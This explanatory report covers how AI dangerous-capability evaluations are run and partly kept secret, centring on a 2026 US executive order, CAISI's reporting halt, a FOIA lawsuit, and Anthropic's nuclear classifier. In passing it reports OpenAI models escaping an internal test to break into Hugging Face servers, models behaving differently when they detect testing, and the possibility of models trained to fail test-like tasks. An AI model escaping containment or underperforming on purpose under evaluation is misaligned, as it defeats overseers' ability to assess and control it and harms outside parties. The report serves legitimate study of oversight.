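# Evaluating AI when findings bearing on national security cannot be published

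## What an AI evaluation contains and why parts of it may be kept secret

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a structured test of what the model can do or how safely it behaves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for knowledge or skill that would help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. AI companies run such tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent groups run others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on AI risks, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about releasing models partly on the results.

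Developers commonly publish evaluation results in a model card or system card. But a result that informs the public may also help an attacker, and a government that tests how well a model hacks may discover a new way to hack. In June 2026 the United States began moving its tests of advanced cyber capability into a classified process under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Outsiders then have to decide how far to trust results they are not allowed to read. People who test computers, telecoms equipment, ciphers and weapons have faced this problem for decades.

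Evaluators test AI models in several ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for weaknesses, changing their approach as they go. An uplift study measures how much a model improves what people can do by comparing people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet.

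### Evaluation and certification

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a system met stated requirements. A laboratory that measures how long a door withstands fire has evaluated the door, but the door is certified only once a recognised body declares that it meets, say, the one-hour standard. Unlike an evaluation, certification therefore needs requirements fixed in advance and an issuer whose word others accept.

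So far, there are few standards against which AI can be certified. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, judges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Mature safety-critical industries often hold their systems to numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about AI. They also found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A test that finds no danger therefore provides some evidence of safety, but much less than a certificate would.

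### The parts of an evaluation

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist of what a public report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain. Its headings run from the threat to the interpretation of the results. For questions of secrecy, it is more useful to divide an evaluation slightly differently: the threat considered, the test items, the method, the score, the threshold, the verdict, and any weakness found. An evaluator can publish or withhold each of these separately.

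In a hypothetical evaluation, a government institute wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal gang cut off a region's electricity. A full description of this threat covers who the attackers are, what they want and what they can already do without the model. The institute's engineers build a copy of a power company's network, with forty machines and twelve barriers between the first foothold and the grid's controls. The copy and its barriers are the test items. The method covers how the engineers run the model. They switch off its safeguards, give it ordinary hacking software and let it make ten attempts of up to 48 hours each. For comparison, they give the same task to three penetration testers, professionals whom companies pay to break into their systems.

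The model reaches the grid controls in four of the ten attempts, which is its score. Before the test, the institute had decided that three or more successes would count as serious help to the gang. The verdict is therefore that the model crossed the threshold, and the institute advises the developer to offer it only to vetted customers. The test also reveals a weakness that nobody had planned to look for. In two of the successful attempts, the model got in through a flaw in a remote-access program that real power companies use, and the program's maker does not know about it. A weakness can also be in the model itself, for example if a particular wording gets past its safeguards.

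Each of these parts is of limited use to a reader without the others. If the institute publishes only the verdict, nobody outside can see that it was close. Four successes in ten attempts give a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 69 percent for the true success rate, which includes the 30 percent threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask that reports include both the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

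The score means little without the method. If the engineers had left the safeguards on or given the model poor tools, it might have scored zero, and a reader could not have known whether the model lacked the ability or the test had failed to reveal it. This problem also occurs in real evaluations. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside testers added scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and found stronger cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

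Thresholds are often public, but seldom in a form that lets anyone check a score against them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's thresholds. The "High" level covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and "Critical" covers those that open a new route to such harm "with no ready precedent". A group inside the company approves the threat models behind these levels, and no third party validates them. Whether a model has reached a threshold can also be uncertain. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, but it could not rule out that further testing would show that the model had.

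### Reasons for withholding

The most obvious reason to withhold part of an evaluation is that publishing it would help attackers. Researchers call information that may do harm when shared an information hazard. In the invented test, the remote-access flaw is an information hazard, at least until the maker repairs it, and so is the step-by-step record of a successful break-in. The method may be one too. Song and colleagues think that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model, as distinct from testing for them, could be sensitive to share. But they think a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may well find it in its own interest to warn others.

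To serve both needs, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave the hazardous details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. This is both partial publication, the release of only some parts of an evaluation, and a simple form of tiered access, in which vetted readers see more than the public does. The public still has to trust the third party.

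Intelligence agencies also want secrecy so that they don't reveal whom they are monitoring. Suppose the institute chose a power network because an agency had been reading the gang's messages. If the institute then published a precise account of the threat, it would alert the gang that someone was reading them. The institute would therefore need to hide the details of the threat, even though they can look like the most harmless part of the evaluation. It could perhaps publish a version with a generic gang.

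A test also loses its value once developers know the questions. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model's score rises without a matching rise in ability, a problem known as data contamination. Developers may also tune a model to the test on purpose. This is called scheme gaming, which means meeting the rules of a test in ways that defeat its purpose. Song and colleagues describe as the ideal a "double-blind" arrangement in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's internal parameters and the developer cannot know exactly which tests the evaluator runs. These risks are a reason to keep the questions and some of the method secret, but it is hard to see how they could justify hiding a score. Secrecy is not a complete defence either, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

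An evaluation may involve trade secrets because the evaluator may need access to information that a developer's competitors would also want, such as an unreleased model or how its safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, namely to protect intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model. They add that this secrecy can also conceal problematic practices, including the use of unlicensed data.

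The remaining reason for secrecy is embarrassment, though nobody gives it openly. The model may have done badly after its developer had called it safe, or the institute may have misconfigured its copy of the network and wasted a month. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

### What US secrecy rules allow

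US officials are not allowed to classify information to avoid embarrassment. How well that ban works depends on the rules around it, most of which are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

The law restricts classified information to people who hold a security clearance (an official finding of eligibility), have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information. An authorised official may classify only what the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. "Confidential", "Secret" and "Top Secret" mark rising degrees of damage.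 Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something more.

Controlled unclassified information is a tier below classified information. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) says agencies should give access when doing so furthers a lawful government purpose and no other restriction applies. Readers don't need a clearance, so an agency could show it to a university or a company under a written agreement.

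Officials may not classify information to cover up lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Agencies also may not use the lower marking to avoid embarrassment or to hide negligence or ineptitude.

The ban is probably weaker in practice than it sounds. An outsider cannot tell whether a withheld page conceals a dangerous flaw, a blunder, or both. People who already have lawful access may challenge a marking and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders may also request a review, but an agency can refuse to confirm that a record exists if its existence is secret. Congress evidently saw a problem, since the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* records that a Reducing Over-Classification Act became law in October 2010, less than ten months after the order. The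 ban binds only the government, so a company that withholds a bad result from its own tests breaks neither rule.

The rules favour dividing a document over classifying all of it. Under the White House order, officials must mark which portions of a document are classified. If only a small part is classified, they should move that part into a separate addendum whenever practicable, or else prepare a version that more people can read.

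### Limits on biological and chemical testing

In biology and chemistry, the law can shape a test before anyone decides what to publish. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or who publish such a study, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The problem is greatest in real-world uplift studies, where people would have to attempt the task itself. Researchers therefore often measure how much a model helps people with a similar but harmless proxy task, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

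A proxy lets researchers publish the items, the method and the score with much less risk of teaching anyone to make a weapon, but the argument that connects the proxy to the weapon is harder to publish. Growing a harmless bacterium may be much easier than producing and spreading a dangerous one, or it may take nearly the same skill. To show which is true, a specialist would have to discuss the details that the proxy was meant to avoid.

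The results are mixed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone with proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have been representative, and they quickly became outdated as models improved. Relevant data is often classified, especially data on states' own use of AI. Evaluators report their results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. Most evaluations also cover one tool at a time, whereas a real weapons effort might combine several. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether these evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Publishing more would solve only some of these problems, since thorough studies are also rare and expensive.

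### Four questions for any partly secret evaluation

Four questions help in judging any scheme that keeps part of an evaluation secret, whether the evaluation is of an AI model, a cipher or a missile.

- Who controls the evaluator? Evaluator independence means freedom from those who gain or lose by the result, in pay, appointment, access and the right to publish. The invented institute takes no money from the developer. If its own government hopes to use the model against foreign networks, though, it is not independent of everyone who cares about the verdict.
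- How can the scheme be gamed? The developer might train the model to fail on networks that look like tests, or submit a more heavily guarded version than the one it means to sell. An evaluator that depends on repeat business might build an easy network.
- Who else can rely on the result? A neighbouring country with the same remote-access program in its power stations must either accept a verdict it cannot inspect or repeat the test. Some states have mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's certificates without testing again.
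- What knowledge is lost? If the institute keeps the flaw to itself, the program's maker cannot repair it. If it keeps the method to itself, other evaluators can neither copy the test nor find the mistakes in it.

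## The United States moves AI cyber testing into a classified process

Until June 2026, the US government tested advanced AI models mainly through a small civilian office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and published some of its findings. In June, President Trump put security officials in charge of measuring how well models can hack, and CAISI's public reports on models stopped. Outsiders have trouble judging the new process because the government has withheld its rules and results.

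### CAISI's record before June 2026

CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with it or its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them. The government had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

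Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. The trade publication ExecutiveGov, citing NIST's announcement, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards.

Two of CAISI's public reports, in September 2025 and May 2026, covered models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) later credited CAISI with exposing security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, so that researchers and businesses could avoid them. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them, and a US agency has little to lose by publishing a Chinese company's faults. A report on an American developer's unreleased model is riskier to publish, since the developer could stop cooperating.

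In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI also asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on draft guidance meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

Within a week of the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website. The page showed an error on Monday 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Officials did not immediately explain the removal. It now looks like a first step towards the secrecy that followed, but that is a guess about the department's motive.

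### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June after an argument over how long the government should have access to each model. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days of access. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, the procurement specialist Jessica Tillipman (2026) recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, and that twelve days later Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days.

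Under Section 3, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up the new system. The NSA breaks into foreign communications and protects American ones, while CISA helps defend civilian networks. NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role.

These officials had to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see even its own result. Section 3 does not cover chemical and biological capabilities.

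It is less clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. In the text that the White House published, the sentence after the one about setting the threshold gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. Read literally, this means that the director sets the threshold. Tillipman, a procurement specialist, takes it to mean that the director also designates individual models. Senator Budd reads the order as letting the director decide when to share assessments. Given this disagreement, a small developer's lawyer is unlikely to be sure which reading is right.

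The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the model goes to these partners, so the public may wait much longer than a month.

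Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under a later clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disputes a designation has no remedy under the order itself.

Tillipman compares a covered designation to a classified risk label. The government judges that a model is capable enough to need special handling, but customers learn nothing from the designation about whether the model is safe, which makes it nearly the opposite of a certificate. It is also unclear what happens after 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that government testers and developers may still disagree by then about how serious a weakness is or how to repair it.

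### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order, although nothing in section 3 requires CAISI to stop publishing. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Testing continued internally. CAISI's later silence makes the Journal's account credible, but it is unclear why a pause prompted by a cyber order would cover all of CAISI's model reports.

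Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser on 26 June, welcoming the NSA's expertise and asking that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had been showing the world how Chinese models compared with American ones. This argument is useful because it accepts the administration's own priorities: if the aim is to compete with China, silence about DeepSeek's weaknesses works against it.

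Five months later, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reported that the center was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

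Some work on methods has appeared since. In late October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November, CAISSI asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

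A published method is useful because outside researchers can criticise and reuse it. But the DualChem scores come from Scale, and the November draft is guidance on how to run a test. By early December there was no sign that CAISSI had resumed publishing its own findings on named models.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed it could stop a release without the new process. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access was suspended worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit later filed in a lawsuit over the government's rules. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.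 The government had never used this export-control authority on access to an AI model.

The public has not seen the evidence behind the directive. The Brennan Center says another company had apparently warned officials that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon may have given that warning, but this is an inference from two separate accounts. The classified benchmarks are very unlikely to have played a part, since officials had barely begun to design them.

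Access to Mythos 5 returned first to "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies. Protect Democracy notes that neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. The bureau lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had changed its plans. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview and said publicly that the government had asked it to. It also told the government which partners were taking part. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

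### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not describe the contents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official conceded the framework was not classified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The benchmarks and the threshold, however, are classified.

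The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public release, which makes sense, since a test of an early version may reveal little about the product customers get.

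The same people said that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. It explicitly disclaims any restriction on such models after their release. The government may have excluded them for practical reasons, because nobody can recall a downloaded model and a 30-day review of one already in circulation would achieve little. But attackers can use open models without any company monitoring them. CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had covered open models.

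### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release requested records unless an exemption applies. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. The group asked for the framework's text, the participants and their terms of participation, how the government chooses trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July under another part of the order.

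The group sued on 1 September, after none of the agencies had produced any records. It asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September. It deliberately excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds from its request, saying it wanted only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". This usefully narrowed the dispute, because publishing a procedure helps an attacker much less than publishing a test.

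The science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior science officials were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records in a joint filing on 15 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

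On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It supplied a Vaughn index, a list that describes each record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries.

| Withheld records | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
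|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners for a covered model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government argued that it drew the partner lists from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as legal advice and internal deliberation. The government also said that it could not separate any part of the records for release.

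The claim under Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information, seems to conflict with the White House official's treatment of the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the document may have been classified later. The 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, as long as a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is true. A judge could examine the question, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November, and no later one is known.

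Even so, the index confirms that the framework exists, runs to seven pages and dates from the day before the deadline. The email dates show that officials were already clearing trusted partners on 25 June, one day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and five weeks before they finished writing the framework. It is not known whether the classified threshold already existed in June. Officials may have been calling models "covered" before they had defined the term, or they may have applied the label later, when they drew up the index.

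### The government's case for secrecy

The administration has offered little public justification for the secrecy beyond its legal exemptions, but there is a reasonable case for much of it. Developers could game published test questions, and published threat details could expose intelligence sources. Even Tillipman, who criticizes the system, accepts that the test set should stay confidential.

A similar argument applies to the threshold. If developers knew the exact score at which a model became covered, they could tune a model to score just below it. A foreign government could learn from it what level of attack worries American officials. Detailed results might also help criminals choose which model to steal or misuse, by showing that one breaks into networks far more often than its rivals.

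The list of trusted partners is sensitive too. These organisations hold powerful hacking tools before everyone else has had time to fix their software, so publishing the list would give thieves targets. Developers might also be less willing to hand over unreleased models, especially with the safeguards off, if they feared details would leak to competitors.

These arguments are much weaker for the framework itself. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency reviews a model, how a developer can object, or what happens on day 31. Some passages in its seven pages may well be sensitive, but the government claims that not one sentence can be released, and it has supported that strong claim only with general descriptions.

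### What developers, customers and Congress cannot tell

A developer outside the August meetings cannot know whether its next model will count as covered. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Even the invited companies seem to have received a definition without a clear boundary. They can ask the government about a particular model, but this helps only a little when a company must decide a year ahead how much to spend on training or when to promise a product to customers.

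A business customer that had built a service on Fable 5 lost it within ninety minutes in June, for reasons it could not examine. Protect Democracy adds that customers cannot tell whether their suppliers or competitors have early access to a new model. If the model finds software flaws faster than people can, even a few weeks' head start could be very valuable.

Congress has had to consider legislation without seeing the rules. GOLD EAGLE appears to depend on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and those protections were due to expire at the end of September. A senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Protect Democracy objected that Congress was being asked to renew the protections without knowing the clearinghouse's terms or legal basis. The complaint states that Congress has not seen the rules. Some members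 may have had private briefings, though none are on the public record.

Independent evaluators also lose information about what the government tests. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, which drew on about 1,300 records of what the models had done. Protect Democracy contrasts these publications with the government's silence, which it says leaves people now working on the problem unable to know whether the federal review tests for such escapes or whether their repairs conflict with its requirements. The comparison is a little generous to the companies, since OpenAI could hardly have hidden a break-in at another firm, but the reports do show that detailed safety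 findings can be published within weeks.

American allies are in much the same position as the smaller developers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

### Whether the system amounts to licensing

Section 3 is voluntary and disclaims any legal requirement to get permission first, so the framework is not a licensing scheme, at least on paper. The leading developers welcomed the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step.

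The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this still amounts to licensing. It says the government sets secret standards, decides who gets early access, and has shown that it can keep a model off the market, and that these steps together create a licensing regime even though no single one does. After what happened to Anthropic on 12 June, OpenAI could hardly treat a request to limit GPT-5.6 as optional. The Brennan Center makes a similar point about an earlier dispute. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

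Some of this argument goes beyond the evidence. The think tank imagines the administration giving one political party early access to a model before an election, but it has no evidence that officials have done this. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government's limits on two releases in June are well documented, but the claim that it imposed them to punish Anthropic or frighten OpenAI is an inference, and allies of the administration deny that the feud with Anthropic played a role.

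The disclaimer in section 3 only prevents that section from being read as a licensing power. It does not affect export-control law, which the Commerce Department used to act against Anthropic. The framework can therefore be voluntary while a developer that stays out still risks an order from a different office.

Tillipman expects the pressure to come from government purchasing instead. Most agencies that buy AI cannot measure a model's hacking ability themselves, so they will want to rely on a central assessment. They might favour suppliers whose models have been through the process at first and later require it. Similarly, FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them, and then became law. But FedRAMP's requirements are public, so companies can read them before applying. Tillipman would likewise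 publish the AI standard and keep only the threat details secret.

This was a prediction in June, and it is not publicly known whether any agency has made participation a condition of a contract. The best test of the licensing claim would be for a leading developer to decline the review and release a closed model anyway, but none is publicly known to have tried.

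## AI safety tests published in part: nuclear, biological and cyber examples

The White House has released almost nothing about its cyber tests, but evaluators of equally sensitive subjects have published much more. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, the British government and a group led by Microsoft each released part of a test related to nuclear weapons, computer break-ins or dangerous proteins. They held back different parts, so outsiders could check some of their claims much better than others.

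### Anthropic's nuclear tests with the US government

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test whether people could use the models to help develop a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed nobody had put such an advanced model in a top-secret environment before.

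When Anthropic announced the tests that November, it disclosed no findings. The public learned who was testing which models and roughly what they were looking for, but not what the experts asked, how often Claude gave a worrying answer, or whether it could provide information that needed to be kept secret. Anthropic said it would share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. An NNSA official spoke publicly about the work, so outsiders could be fairly sure that the tests had taken place, but they could not check anything else.

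Some of this secrecy was unavoidable because US law treats nuclear weapons differently from other secrets. Most information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 automatically classes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some data on nuclear materials and energy, as Restricted Data. People call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, and each item stays restricted until the government removes it from the category.

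The government has read the Act as covering people who work out a design without seeing any official document. It's unclear whether the US Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court settled the question.

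Under the government's interpretation of Restricted Data, a chatbot trained only on public textbooks could still produce it by working out a real design detail. Most of Anthropic's staff would lack the clearance to handle the answer and the knowledge to check it. The NNSA's experts could check it, but they might reveal a secret by confirming it. Even a list of which questions Claude answered correctly could therefore be sensitive. An overall verdict, for instance that Claude added little to what a library offers, would reveal far less, but Anthropic did not publish one when it announced the tests.

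### The nuclear classifier and its 96 percent accuracy

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defence they could describe in public. They developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs based on its red-teaming. The list was controlled but unclassified, so Anthropic's engineers could work with it.

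Testing the classifier was harder because the NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

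In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Axios' August 2025 article on the launch, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, reports that the classifier labelled 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations as benign.

Anthropic didn't publish the mix of prompts, but it can be calculated from the error rates. Every error was a missed weapons query, so the overall error rate of 3.8 percent equals the 5.2 percent miss rate multiplied by the harmful share of prompts. Dividing 0.038 by 0.052 gives about 0.73, so nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. The share is far lower in real conversations. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare, and presumably very few of those come from people who want a bomb.

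This matters most for the false alarms. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of benign prompts could still make no mistakes on a sample that small. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would be a problem in practice. If 10 out of 10,000 nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 100 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong.

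The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic applied it to a share of live conversations. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red-teamers were not trying to test the classifier, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed.

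Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of testing and did not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had not used in earlier rounds. If it reused prompts, the classifier may have scored well partly because Anthropic had fitted it to them. The figures also measure agreement with labels that the NNSA endorsed. If the NNSA's list of warning signs omits one, the prompts may omit it too, and the classifier would score just as well.

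The red-teaming is even harder to interpret. If the experts found that Claude could not help with a weapon, its safeguards might have worked, or its training data might have lacked the relevant information. In the second case, we could infer little from the result about a later model that had different training data or was better at physics. A sceptic might also doubt that chatbots matter much here, because a would-be bomb maker's hardest task is usually to get enough enriched uranium or plutonium. That seems to me the strongest reason to doubt that the threat is large, though it isn't an argument against an inexpensive filter.

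An outsider can confirm very little of this. Anthropic offered its approach to other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so a competitor could build a similar classifier to test the method, but that would not verify Anthropic's figures.

### The DNA-screening study

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for the genes of known toxins and other dangerous proteins. AI protein design tools can now "paraphrase" a protein, rewriting its sequence in a way that may preserve its function. This raised the question of whether the screening software would still recognise the gene for the rewritten protein.

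Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker first tested the screening used by DNA synthesis companies before a workshop in October 2023. They used AI to produce alternative genetic codes for the toxin ricin and sent them to four companies. Virtually all the codes passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised the three not to distribute their paper.

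Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. They spent much of the next two years getting the screening software repaired. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Horvitz and several of the same collaborators, describes an effort that brought together people from several sectors.

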